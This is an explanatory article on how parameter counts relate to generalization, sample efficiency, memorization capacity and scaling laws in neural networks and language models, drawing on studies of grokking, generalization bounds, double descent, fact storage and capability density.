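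Larger volumes don't always mean better generalization. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) compared networks trained on 1, 10 and 100 percent of the MNIST training images. All of them fit the smallest training set, and those trained on more images generalized much better. But the networks trained only on the smallest set had the largest volumes when measured on the loss for that set. Training on a small dataset therefore misses better solutions that take up little space. Adding data shrank nearly all the volumes, but it shrank those of the worse solutions faster, so the volumes of the better solutions became relatively large.

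### Memorizing and generalizing at different speeds

If volume doesn't determine the outcome, a network may end at whichever solution gradient descent reaches first. The clearest examples come from *grokking*, which Power and colleagues described in 2022. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then learns to generalize.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, studied this in two-layer transformers that learned division modulo a prime number p, where numbers wrap around after p − 1, so every answer is between 0 and p − 1. They trained on half of all possible problems and tested on the other half. For p = 113, that makes 6,328 training problems, whose answers would take about 43,000 bits to memorize. Song and Ye separately tested how much random data these networks can store, and calculated from the results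 that a network needs about 55,000 parameters to store all the training answers for this prime.

The smallest networks learned neither the training problems nor the new ones. Networks somewhat larger than the size needed to memorize the training answers generalized immediately. Only still larger networks consistently showed grokking, memorizing first and generalizing afterwards, so room to memorize was not enough to produce it.

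Song and Ye explain this as a race between generalizing and memorizing. They measured how long each network took to generalize on the real problems and how long it took to memorize an equal number of random answers. Both times fell as the networks grew, but at first memorizing sped up much faster. By one of their fitted formulas, a network needs about 3,100 passes through the data to memorize a dataset that would fill half its capacity, but only about 190 for one that would fill a quarter. Generalizing sped up roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

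In Song and Ye's main comparison, which covered ten primes, the network size at which memorizing became faster than generalizing predicted the size at which consistent grokking began. The rank correlation was 0.988, though grokking typically began at a size about 32 percent below this crossing point. The crossing point was a better predictor than capacity alone. Song and Ye's formulas also predicted that no network of any size would consistently grok above a prime of about 168. They found exceptions at 173, 181 and 191, but none among the sizes they tested at 193, 197 and 199. The 32 percent gap changed with the training settings, and their tests of different depths and starting weights were inconclusive. The time to generalize may also include some memorizing, so the two times are not completely separate measurements.

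The race explains why memorizing can come first, but not why the network later abandons it. Song and Ye cite an explanation by Varma and colleagues, in which the network learns to memorize quickly, but generalizing needs smaller weights, so weight decay gradually favours it. Volume doesn't seem to explain the change. Fan and colleagues found that during grokking on modular arithmetic, the network moves steadily from a solution with a large local volume to one with a small local volume. They caution that many small regions could together take up more space than a few large ones, and local volume measures only one region at a time.

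The number of possible settings therefore doesn't predict which function training will pick. A better starting point is each function's volume, meaning how many of the settings that fit the data produce it, but this fails when gradient descent reaches one kind of solution much faster than another. The evidence that speed can override volume is strongest for small training sets and simple arithmetic. It is unknown whether speed or volume matters more in language models, because the measurement of Pythia gives the volume of one trained model and not of the alternatives that training could have reached.

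## Sample efficiency, or how many examples are needed

*Sample efficiency* is how few examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. Counting is more useful here than for predicting which function training will produce, because a theorem converts the number of functions a learner chooses from into a number of examples that is always enough. But for the running example, the theorem can give 222,000 or 75 examples, depending on what we count.

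### The finite-class bound

Suppose a learner chooses from a finite hypothesis class H and always finds a function that gets all m training examples right. Call a function bad if it is wrong on more than a share ε of new inputs. A bad function gets one random example right with a probability below 1 − ε, so it gets all m right with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad functions, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H| e^(−εm). To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

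m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Only the logarithm of |H| matters, so squaring the number of functions merely doubles the first term.

For the running example, suppose we want at most 10 percent errors (ε = 0.1) with 95 percent confidence (δ = 0.05). If we count the 2^32,016 settings, ln |H| is about 22,192 and the bound asks for about 222,000 examples. If we count the 2^128 functions, ln |H| is 88.7 and the bound asks for about 917. Both are strange answers for a problem with 128 possible inputs. (The examples are random draws, so the same input can come up many times.)

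The bound gives a sufficient number of examples, but fewer can be enough. If all 128 inputs are equally likely, about 350 random examples will include at least 90 percent of them with 95 percent probability. A lookup table would then meet the target even if it were wrong on every unseen input. The bound is too high because it adds up the chances of a bad fit for every member of H and ignores their overlap. When we count settings, each function enters the sum 2^31,888 times on average. Even when we count each function only once, many bad functions agree on most inputs, so they tend to fit the same examples.

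### Weighting functions by their probability

The derivation divides the allowed failure probability δ equally among the functions, but we can divide it in any way we like. Let P be a probability distribution over functions that we fix before seeing the data, and give each function f the share δP(f). The shares still add up to δ. A bad function f then stays within its share if

m ≥ (ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

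A natural choice for P is the prior over functions that random settings produce. Under the Zipf law that Valle Pérez and colleagues fitted, the most common function has a probability of 1/88.7, so its logarithmic term is about 4.5. If all functions were equally likely, the term would be 88.7.

| What we count | Logarithmic term | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| all settings | 22,192 | about 222,000 |
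| all functions | 88.7 | about 917 |
| the most common function, weighted by the prior | 4.5 | about 75 |
| the 1,000th most common function | 11.4 | about 144 |
| the least common function | 93.2 | about 962 |

Every row uses the same network and accuracy target, and only the measure of size differs. The least common function needs slightly more examples than it would with equal weights, because raising the probability of some functions lowers that of others. The guarantee holds for any P chosen in advance, even one that describes the network badly, though a poor choice weakens the bound for the functions that training finds.

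### Bounds that guarantee nothing

We can also fix the number of examples and solve for the error. With 64 random examples, the upper bound on the error rate is 12 percent for the most common function, 143 percent if we count all functions, and about 34,700 percent if we count all settings. No error rate can exceed 100 percent, so the last two bounds are *vacuous*. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that classical measures of complexity often give vacuous bounds for language models, which have billions of parameters.

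For networks with real-valued parameters, |H| is infinite, and the VC dimension d replaces log |H| in the bound. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, d/ε examples are enough, and any learner needs about that many for the worst distribution of inputs. But Zhang and colleagues trained networks that could fit almost any labels on 50,000 images. A yes/no network that can fit every labelling of its training images has a VC dimension at least as large as the training set, so the bound gives no useful guarantee. These networks generalize on real photographs because neither the photographs nor the functions found by training are the worst case.

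A *uniform convergence* bound limits the gap between training error and true error for every function in a class at once. Leaving out the functions that training never reaches can tighten the bound. Many newer bounds do this by measuring the trained weights, for instance how far they moved from their starting values.

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested such bounds on five-layer networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. Ten times as much data cut the error on new digits by a factor of about 2.7 but raised the bounds almost fivefold, because the weights moved further during training when there were more examples to fit. This problem was less severe when each training step used more examples.

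They also proved that for some problems no uniform bound can work, even one that covers only functions that training picks, all with low error. In their simplest case, each input to a linear classifier has a few coordinates that indicate the label and a very large number that contain only random noise. Training adds up the examples, so the weights include their noise too. On a training example, the useful coordinates contribute 4 towards the right answer, and the example's own noise contributes about 32 more. On a new input, the noise contributes almost nothing, because two random directions in a space with so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The useful coordinates therefore determine the output, and the classifier is almost always right.

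Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example gives a dataset that was just as likely to come up as the original, but the classifier gets every example in it wrong, since 4 − 32 = −28. A uniform bound may exclude a small share of possible datasets, but it has to exclude the same ones for every function. Each function has its own reversed dataset, and together these make up too large a share to exclude. The bound is therefore close to 100 percent, even though every function it covers generalizes well.

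Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units that learned to tell apart points on two spheres, one slightly larger than the other. Its error on new points fell steadily as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network got all of them wrong. They conjecture that deep networks generally learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny irregularities near the training data.

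Their proof doesn't rule out uniform bounds for networks trained with weight decay or other explicit regularization, and it doesn't contradict the classical theorems about VC dimension. As *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains, uniform convergence can be necessary for learning in general and still fail to explain why one algorithm succeeds on one kind of data.

### Double descent and effective parameters

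Statistics textbooks describe a model's error on new data as a U-shaped curve. As the model gets more parameters, the error first falls because the model can capture more of the pattern, then rises because it also fits the noise. In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues reported that the error often falls again if we keep adding parameters. They called this *double descent*. The error tends to peak where the model has just enough parameters to fit every training example. In linear regression, exactly one setting of the parameters fits the data at that point, and it has to fit all the noise. With more parameters, infinitely many settings fit, and the usual method picks the one with the smallest weights.

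*A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) argues that the non-neural examples of double descent, which seem to prove that having too many parameters is harmless, result from adding two different kinds of parameters and plotting them on one axis. Curth and colleagues repeated Belkin and colleagues' experiments with decision trees, which sort inputs into groups called leaves and predict the average label in each. Belkin and colleagues had first given a single tree more and more leaves until it couldn't grow any further, then added more trees and averaged their predictions. When Curth and colleagues varied leaves and trees separately, adding leaves gave a U-shaped or steadily falling error curve, while adding trees only lowered the error. The second descent began where the original experiment switched from adding leaves to adding trees, and Curth and colleagues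 could move or remove the peak in error by switching earlier.

The switch is harder to see in linear regression, where the experiment increased the number of features computed from each input. Curth and colleagues proved that with n examples and more than n features, the smallest-weight solution is equivalent to combining the features into n new ones without using the labels, then fitting n coefficients to those. Additional features therefore improve the n combinations without adding fitted coefficients. Curth and colleagues could produce as many peaks as they liked by alternating between the two ways of adding parameters.

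They also propose a count that works for all these methods. Each method's prediction for an input x is a weighted sum of the n training labels,

ŷ(x) = s₁(x) y₁ + … + sₙ(x) yₙ

and the *effective number of parameters* is

p = n × average of (s₁(x)² + … + sₙ(x)²)

where the average is over the inputs of interest. With 10,000 examples, a method that copies the label of the nearest one has a single weight of 1, so p is 10,000. A method that averages the ten nearest has ten weights of 0.1, whose squares add up to 0.1, so p is 1,000. Averaging ten large trees can have a similar effect, with ten times as many raw parameters but far fewer effective ones.

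When Curth and colleagues plotted error against the effective number of parameters, p, on new inputs, the second descent disappeared and the curves were U-shaped again for trees, boosting (trees trained one after another to correct earlier errors) and linear regression. Measuring p on new inputs matters because a regression that fits its training data perfectly predicts each training label from that label alone, so on the training inputs p stays at n however many features we add. Computing p requires a trained model, so we can't use it to decide in advance how much data to collect. Curth and colleagues also leave open whether p explains double descent in deep networks.

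### Compressed size

For deep networks, the most successful replacement for the raw count is the length of a description of the trained model. If we choose a P that gives short descriptions a high probability, ln(1/P) is at most about 0.69 times the compressed size in bits, plus a small correction. A large model that compresses well then counts as small. When the training error isn't zero, the bound takes a slightly different form:

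true loss ≤ training loss + Δ √((ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m))

where Δ is the range of possible losses. This is a simple relative of the *PAC-Bayes* bounds, in which the learner may choose a distribution over functions instead of a single one, and the penalty depends on how far that distribution is from P.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues obtained the first such bounds for the pretraining of language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023). The loss is the average number of bits needed to encode the next token using the model's predictions. It has no upper limit, because a model can give the right token a probability close to zero. To cap it, they mixed each prediction with a small amount of uniform guessing. They treated whole documents as the independent examples, and because there are far fewer documents than parameters, they had to compress the model severely.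 To do this, they trained only a short list of numbers, which a fixed random matrix expanded into changes to the network's starting weights.

For a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, this guaranteed a loss of at most 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for guessing. The compressed model's measured loss on new documents was 10.53 bits, and it often wrote ungrammatical text. The same network trained normally had a loss of 4.35 bits, but its bound was 70.76, too high to guarantee that it would do better than guessing.

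A year later, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) treated each token as an example. This gave it so many more examples that it could use ordinary trained models and simply round their weights to a few bits each. The table compares the two approaches.

| Model | Examples counted | Guaranteed loss (bits per token) | Guessing |
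|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M parameters, trained in compressed form | documents | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 124M, rounded after training | tokens | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 774M, rounded after training | tokens | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2, 7B, rounded to 2 bits | tokens | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 70B, rounded to 2 bits | tokens | 6.39 | 14.97 |

The token bounds are much stronger, but they get worse as models get larger, even though larger models predict text better. Rounding shortens a model's description, but the length is still proportional to the number of parameters. The token bounds also cover a narrower kind of generalization. They guarantee good predictions if we draw new next tokens for contexts in the data used to compute the bound, but not for new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this guarantee is still informative, because many different tokens can follow most contexts.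 A simple table of how often each token follows the previous few could guarantee at best 10.5 bits on the GPT-2 data.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) accounts for how much the loss varies from token to token. The main penalty in its bound grows with the model's description length per training token, rather than with the square root of that number as in the earlier bound, so it is smaller when the number is well below 1. For a model with 20 training tokens per parameter and weights rounded to 3 bits, the description length is 0.15 bits per training token. In the paper's typical case, the guaranteed loss is about 2.6 bits above a training loss of about 2.9 bits, while guessing gives a loss of about 15.6 bits. The bound improved with model size across the Pythia family.

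2.6 bits is still a poor prediction. Finzi and colleagues note that the measured gap between performance on training text and on new text tends to be extremely small when a model is trained for only a few passes through its data. The two largest terms in their rounding-based bound also don't shrink with scale. They suspected that the information in a model grows more slowly than its parameter count, and a rough estimate from the training curves put it at about the square root of that count.

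*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to describe a trained model that makes the description's length independent of the number of parameters. A student model repeatedly generates candidate training texts, using a random number generator with a known seed. A teacher model, trained on real data and therefore slightly ahead, picks one of them, and the student trains on it. Anyone who has the untrained student, the seed and the list of choices can reproduce the trained student exactly, so the list is a complete description of it. When the student and teacher nearly agree, each choice takes very few bits to record.

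With this measure, larger models had shorter descriptions than smaller ones that reached the same loss, across a hundredfold range of parameter counts. With the training data fixed at 2 billion tokens, the resulting bound improved with model size, as the true loss did. For models with about 20 training tokens per parameter, this bound was also better than the bound from 4-bit rounding, even if rounding didn't worsen the model's performance.

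However, this describes the student, and a model trained in the ordinary way is at best approximately the same. Qiu and colleagues also calculated the length of the list without producing it, since finding the choices could take exponentially long. Computing the length requires running the training, so the method can show that a model learned something simple but can't predict beforehand that it will. Why larger models learn more compressible functions remains unexplained.

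The same approach works after pretraining. P only has to be fixed before the learner sees the new data, so it can favour functions close to an existing model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) therefore counts only the description of how the parameters changed during the additional training. This can be much shorter than a description of the whole model, and then a useful bound needs far fewer examples.

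### The learning coefficient

Another replacement for the parameter count comes from *singular learning theory*, which Sumio Watanabe developed. In a classical statistical model with d parameters, the expected loss on new data exceeds the lowest achievable loss by about d/(2n) after n examples, when n is large. Singular learning theory applies to models in which many parameter settings produce the same function, such as neural networks. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) explains that the excess in these models is about λ/n, where the *learning coefficient* λ takes the place of d/2. With 10,000 examples, a classical model with 2,001 parameters would have an expected excess of about 0.1, while a model with a λ of 50 would have an expected excess of about 0.005.

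The coefficient describes how quickly good settings become rare as we demand a lower loss. Up to a logarithmic factor, the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum is proportional to ε^λ. For a bowl-shaped loss,

L(θ) = θ₁² + … + θ_d²

these settings form a ball of radius √ε, whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. A direction in which the loss doesn't change at all adds nothing to λ. A direction in which the loss grows as θ⁴ is flatter than a bowl near the minimum and adds 1/4 instead of 1/2. The local volumes that Scherlis and Belrose measured are the sizes of such neighbourhoods at one threshold, while λ is the rate at which they shrink.

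A small network studied in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) illustrates the counting. It can represent either five or six features of its input. The solution with six has a lower loss, 0.048 compared with 0.069, but it fixes three more parameters, which raises λ from 7 to 8.5. A Bayesian learner, which weighs all settings by how well they explain the data, trades these off. It approximately minimizes

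nL + λ ln n

Suppose one solution's loss is 0.01 higher than another's, but its λ is 10 lower. The simpler solution is favored until there are about 9,100 examples, and the more accurate one is favored after that. Kasetty and colleagues' two-part description length involves the same kind of trade-off.

Researchers have to estimate λ in large networks. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defined a version of λ for the neighbourhood of a single trained setting. The usual method starts at that setting and takes many small random steps, with one pull towards lower loss and another back to the start. The more the average loss rises along the way, the higher the estimate. According to *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), the estimate also depends on the strength of the pulls and other choices, so researchers look for a range in which it is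 stable.

Researchers have applied the method to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores other models' outputs. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) points out that, at this size, nobody had a reference for how far the random steps should go or had separated the estimate from Fisher information, an older measure of parameter importance. The formula λ/n is also a theorem about Bayesian learners with a lot of data. For networks trained by gradient descent, λ is so far more useful for comparing solutions than for calculating how many examples they need.

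### Counting features instead of parameters

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, count features inside the model. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's internal values as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. If P of the m features in the dictionary ever become active, their measure is

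P ln(em/P)

which is an upper limit on the logarithm of the number of ways to choose P features out of m. Putting it into the finite-class bound gave a guaranteed loss of 14.84 bits for GPT-2 Small, compared with 15.62 for guessing, and 13.60 for Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, compared with 17.97. The measured losses were about 7.4 and 6.4 bits.

These bounds are non-vacuous, but they explain little about why the models generalize. In GPT-2, 24,399 of the 24,576 features were active, so the formula gives about 24,575, almost exactly the dictionary size chosen by whoever trained the autoencoder. The exact logarithm of the number of ways to choose the active features is only about 1,050, because choosing them is the same as choosing the 177 to leave out.

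The bound also applies to a finished model evaluated on 70,000 new sequences. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that averaging the model's loss on those sequences would give a tighter guarantee. With their settings, that average would be within about 0.08 bits of the true value. The number of sequences needed to check a model this way is a different quantity from the number of examples needed to train it.

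### Children and language models

By a common estimate, children hear fewer than 100 million words by about age 13. The Amber dataset, which Lotfi and colleagues used for the LLaMA2 bounds, contains 1.2 trillion tokens, about 12,000 times as many. A token is often shorter than a word, so the ratio in words is somewhat lower. Language models are therefore much less sample-efficient than children, at least if we count only words.

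The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, tests how much of this gap better methods can close. Participants train language models on at most 100 million words. On the organizers' tests, the winning entries in the first round outperformed some models trained on far more text. In the 2024 round, entries that used more computation tended to score higher. More computation can therefore partly make up for a shortage of text, much as more training steps can make up for a shortage of examples in Edelman and colleagues' theorem about hidden parities.

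*Quantifying Generalization Complexity for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that larger language models reach the same performance with fewer examples. The finite-class bound with every setting counted equally would suggest the opposite, since the number of examples it requires rises in proportion to the number of parameters.

Qiu and colleagues trained a model for several passes through 100 million tokens, roughly as much language as a child receives. The training loss kept falling, but the model's description grew faster than the loss improved, so the bound was best after about one pass. They interpret this as the model gradually memorizing its data. But a worse bound doesn't prove that the model performs worse on new text, so this result doesn't establish how many passes are best.

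The word count also leaves out other things children learn from, such as seeing and hearing the things people talk about and getting answers when they speak. Children also start with a brain shaped by evolution, which may make some kinds of language much easier to learn than others. In the prior-weighted bound, such a head start would appear as a higher P(f) for the functions a child needs to learn. A P(f) that is 1,000 times higher lowers the number of examples in the bound by about 6.9/ε, or 69 when ε is 0.1, regardless of how many other functions the learner could represent.

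## What parameter counts do predict in language models

A network's parameter count predicts its *storage capacity*, the amount of arbitrary information it can hold after training, much better than it predicts which function the network will learn or how many examples it will need. The count also helps predict how well a language model will perform, as long as only the model's size and the amount of training data change.

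### Measuring storage with random text

A language model that completes "12 × 12 =" correctly may have memorized the answer or learned to multiply. To measure memorization alone, researchers can train models on random text. Such text has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it only by memorizing it.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used sequences of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token therefore contains log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits of information, and a sequence contains 704. After training a small GPT-style transformer on N sequences, they calculated how many bits it would take to write down the training data with the help of the model's predictions. A token to which the model gives probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, which is 11 for a model that is guessing and close to zero for one that is nearly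 certain. The saving is the amount the model has stored:

bits stored = 704 N − Σ log₂(1/p), summed over all training tokens

With few sequences, the model memorizes everything. As the number of sequences grows, the number of stored bits rises and then levels off at the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, or 3.65 bits per parameter, enough for some 36,000 complete sequences. Across 16 models of different depths and widths, capacity averaged about 3.5 bits per parameter and ranged from 2.9 to 3.9. Morris and colleagues give 3.6 as their overall estimate. (For a single threshold unit, Cover's formula gives about 2 labels per parameter, the same order of magnitude.) A better training method might store more, so these figures are lower limits on what the networks could hold.

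At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes, although its weights take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 7 terabytes of text. Its capacity is about 0.002 bits per training token, so it can't have memorized more than a tiny part of its training data. Most of its ability to predict text must come from patterns that many texts share.

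The models in these storage experiments had only about 80,000 to 7 million parameters, so applying the result to a model with 8 billion is a large extrapolation. Morris and colleagues tested a smaller one. They fitted a formula that uses the ratio of capacity to dataset size to predict how accurately a model's loss on a text can be used to tell whether the text was in its training data. They then trained two GPT-2 models, with 124 million and 1.56 billion parameters, on datasets sized so that the formula predicted particular scores, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

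| Predicted score | Score with 124 million parameters | Score with 1.56 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 53.4 | 54.6 |
| 75 | 65.7 | 71.1 |
| 95 | 98.0 | 95.9 |

One prediction was off by 9 points and the rest by 4 or less. For models trained on at least 100 tokens per parameter, the formula predicts a score of about 50, so this method of detecting training data should fail for a typical text.

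For models trained on real text, performance on new text got worse as the training set approached the model's capacity, then improved rapidly once the training set exceeded it. This is double descent again, with error peaking at a training set size that can be calculated in bits. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room for every example has to store what the examples have in common.

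### Storing facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated up to 20 million fictional people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and city of work. The employer determined the city of work, and the other attributes were random. A birth date had 67,200 possible values, or about 16 bits, and each person's details, excluding the name, came to about 48 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li turned these details into English sentences and trained language models on them.

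The models stored about 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of sizes and shapes. A model with 100 million parameters could therefore store the details of roughly 4 million people. The models could also use the facts to answer questions, so they had done more than memorize sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

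Models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training to store 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, they stored only 1 bit per parameter. When the training data also contained seven junk tokens for every useful one, the models stored about 20 times less useful knowledge, even with 100 exposures to each useful fact. Putting a special marker at the start of every useful text shrank that reduction to a factor of 2. The number of parameters was the same throughout. It sets a rough ceiling on how many facts a model can store, and the training data determine how close the model gets to it.

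The cost of storing something also depends on what it is. After "the cat sat on the", several next words are reasonable, and a good language model has to give each of them a suitable probability. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, studied the last layer of a language model, which converts its internal values into probabilities for the next token. If each context has k equally likely next tokens, the number of contexts this layer can store is proportional to

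number of parameters / k

up to logarithmic factors. One context with ten possible continuations therefore takes up about as much room as ten contexts with one each. The proof covers only the last layer, but Zucchet and colleagues found signs of the same effect in complete models trained on real text. Figures like 2 or 3.6 bits per parameter come from data with one right answer in each place, and may not apply to other kinds of knowledge.

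### Removing most of the settings

A parameter stored in 16 bits holds far less than 16 bits of information. When Morris and colleagues trained their models with 32 bits per parameter instead of 16, average capacity rose 9 percent, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. For the model with 6.86 million parameters, the added precision multiplies the number of possible settings by about 2^(110 million) but adds little to how much the model can memorize.

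*Quantization* means rounding a trained model's weights to fewer bits, usually to save memory and make the model faster. Rounding the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model from 16 bits to 8 leaves only one in 10^(19 billion) of the possible settings. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding to 8 bits did not reduce the number of facts their models could store, even when the models already held as many as they could. Rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity from 2 bits of knowledge per parameter to 0.7.

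Rounding weights to 8 bits does little harm because they stay close to their original values, so the network computes almost the same function. Rounding to 4 bits does more damage, even though 4 bits per weight are enough to store 2 bits of knowledge. A different rounding method, or training at low precision from the start, might preserve more.

### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

If the number of parameters limits how many facts a model can store, we should be able to estimate a model's size from the facts it knows. This would be useful because several AI companies keep their models' sizes secret. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tried it with 1,400 questions, many of them very obscure, such as when a little-known university was founded or what field a computer scientist with few citations works in. A model can't work out the answers by reasoning, so it has to have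 stored them. A founding year between 1500 and 2025, for example, takes about 9 bits to store, however capable the model is.

Li tested 93 open models, whose sizes are public and range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Their accuracy closely followed

accuracy = 0.159 log₁₀ N + constant

where N is the number of parameters, so a model ten times as large got about 16 percentage points more right. The R² was 0.91, which means that the formula accounts for 91 percent of the variation in accuracy. To check the method, Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from its score. The typical error was a factor of about 1.5. For a new model, the 90 percent error band extends about threefold in each direction, so an estimate of 300 billion parameters means somewhere between 100 billion and a trillion.

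Accuracy rises with the logarithm of size because each increase in capacity adds rarer facts. The design of the test also accounts for part of the straight line. Li sorted the questions into seven levels of difficulty using six reference models of increasing size. A question went into a level if that level's reference model got it right and the next smaller one didn't. The levels therefore correspond to steps in model size, and each counts equally towards the score. But this doesn't explain why models from 19 developers fall so close to the same line.

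The test also helps show which parameters store facts. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each token passes through only a few of many blocks of weights, called experts. The active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token. Among 41 such models, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number of active ones (R² of 0.67 compared with 0.41), as we would expect if facts are spread across all the experts. Allen-Zhu and Li had similarly found in experiments that when a model with 32 experts used 8.8 percent of its parameters at a time, an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters stored only 1.3 times as much.

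Newer models were not noticeably better at storing facts. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Benjamin and Lawrence reproduced the first version of the study in a forum post and found several problems. About a quarter of the questions about researchers were ambiguous because several computer scientists had the same name. Contrary to the paper, the code also raised negative scores to zero, which greatly inflated the estimates for the largest models. Benjamin and Lawrence got an R² between 0.78 and 0.92, depending on the method. Their corrections reduced the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, but they don't trust their own figure either, because it depends so heavily on the method. The revised paper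 removed many ambiguous questions and the penalty for wrong answers that had produced the negative scores. It estimates that GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a band from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

The finding that newer models store no more facts than older ones held in every test Benjamin and Lawrence ran, including comparisons of models from the same developer and the same model family.

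A model's score also depends on how often it guesses instead of declining to answer. The method's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus fell from 892 billion parameters for version 4.5 to 236 billion for version 4.8. Li attributes the drop to later versions declining more often, not to their being smaller.

Size predicts other abilities less well than it predicts factual recall. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave 41 open models short stories in which someone moves an object, sometimes while its owner is away. The models had to predict where the owner would look for it. Accuracy was about 8 percentage points higher for each tenfold increase in parameters. Of size, amount of training text and type of training, only size was a significant predictor, and the three together accounted for only 44 percent of the variation in accuracy. The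 best model had 13 billion parameters, fewer than half as many as the largest ones.

### Scaling laws

The best-known predictions from parameter counts concern a model's loss on new text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too little data. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed much of the data from a graph in the paper and refitted the formula.

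| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085.4 | 0.366 |

The loss is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. With α = 0.34, doubling the number of parameters reduces the second term by 21 percent and leaves the other two unchanged.

The loss predicted by the formula depends on the number of training tokens as well as the parameter count. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Its Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly 6ND operations, so the two models needed about the same amount of computation. With the original constants, the predicted loss is 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla did perform better in practice. Results like this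 persuaded many developers to use about 20 training tokens per parameter when they wanted the lowest loss for a given amount of training computation.

The second set of constants gives 2.00 and 1.97. B differs by a factor of five between the two fits, but their predictions for these models differ by at most 2 percent, because different combinations of constants can fit the same measurements almost equally well. The predictions can differ much more outside the range of the data.

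To fit such a formula, researchers vary N and D and keep nearly everything else the same, including the models' general design, the collection of text, the way it is split into tokens and the training method. Changing any of these can change the constants. The formula therefore predicts how a larger version of the same model will perform, but not how good a model with 8 billion parameters will be if someone designs and trains it differently three years later.

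### When the recipe changes

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how much the recipe had improved. They trained a set of small reference models and used a scaling law to estimate how reference models of other sizes would score on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. For any other model, they could then calculate its effective size, the number of parameters a reference model would need for the same score. A model's *capability density* is

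density = effective number of parameters / actual number of parameters

Among 29 open models released since 2023, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. Tsinghua University later reported a doubling time of about 3.5 months for February 2023 to April 2025 in *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, a model could match one from a year earlier with about an eleventh of the parameters. For example, Xiao and colleagues found that MiniCPM, with 2.4 billion parameters, performed at least as well as the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model released four months earlier.

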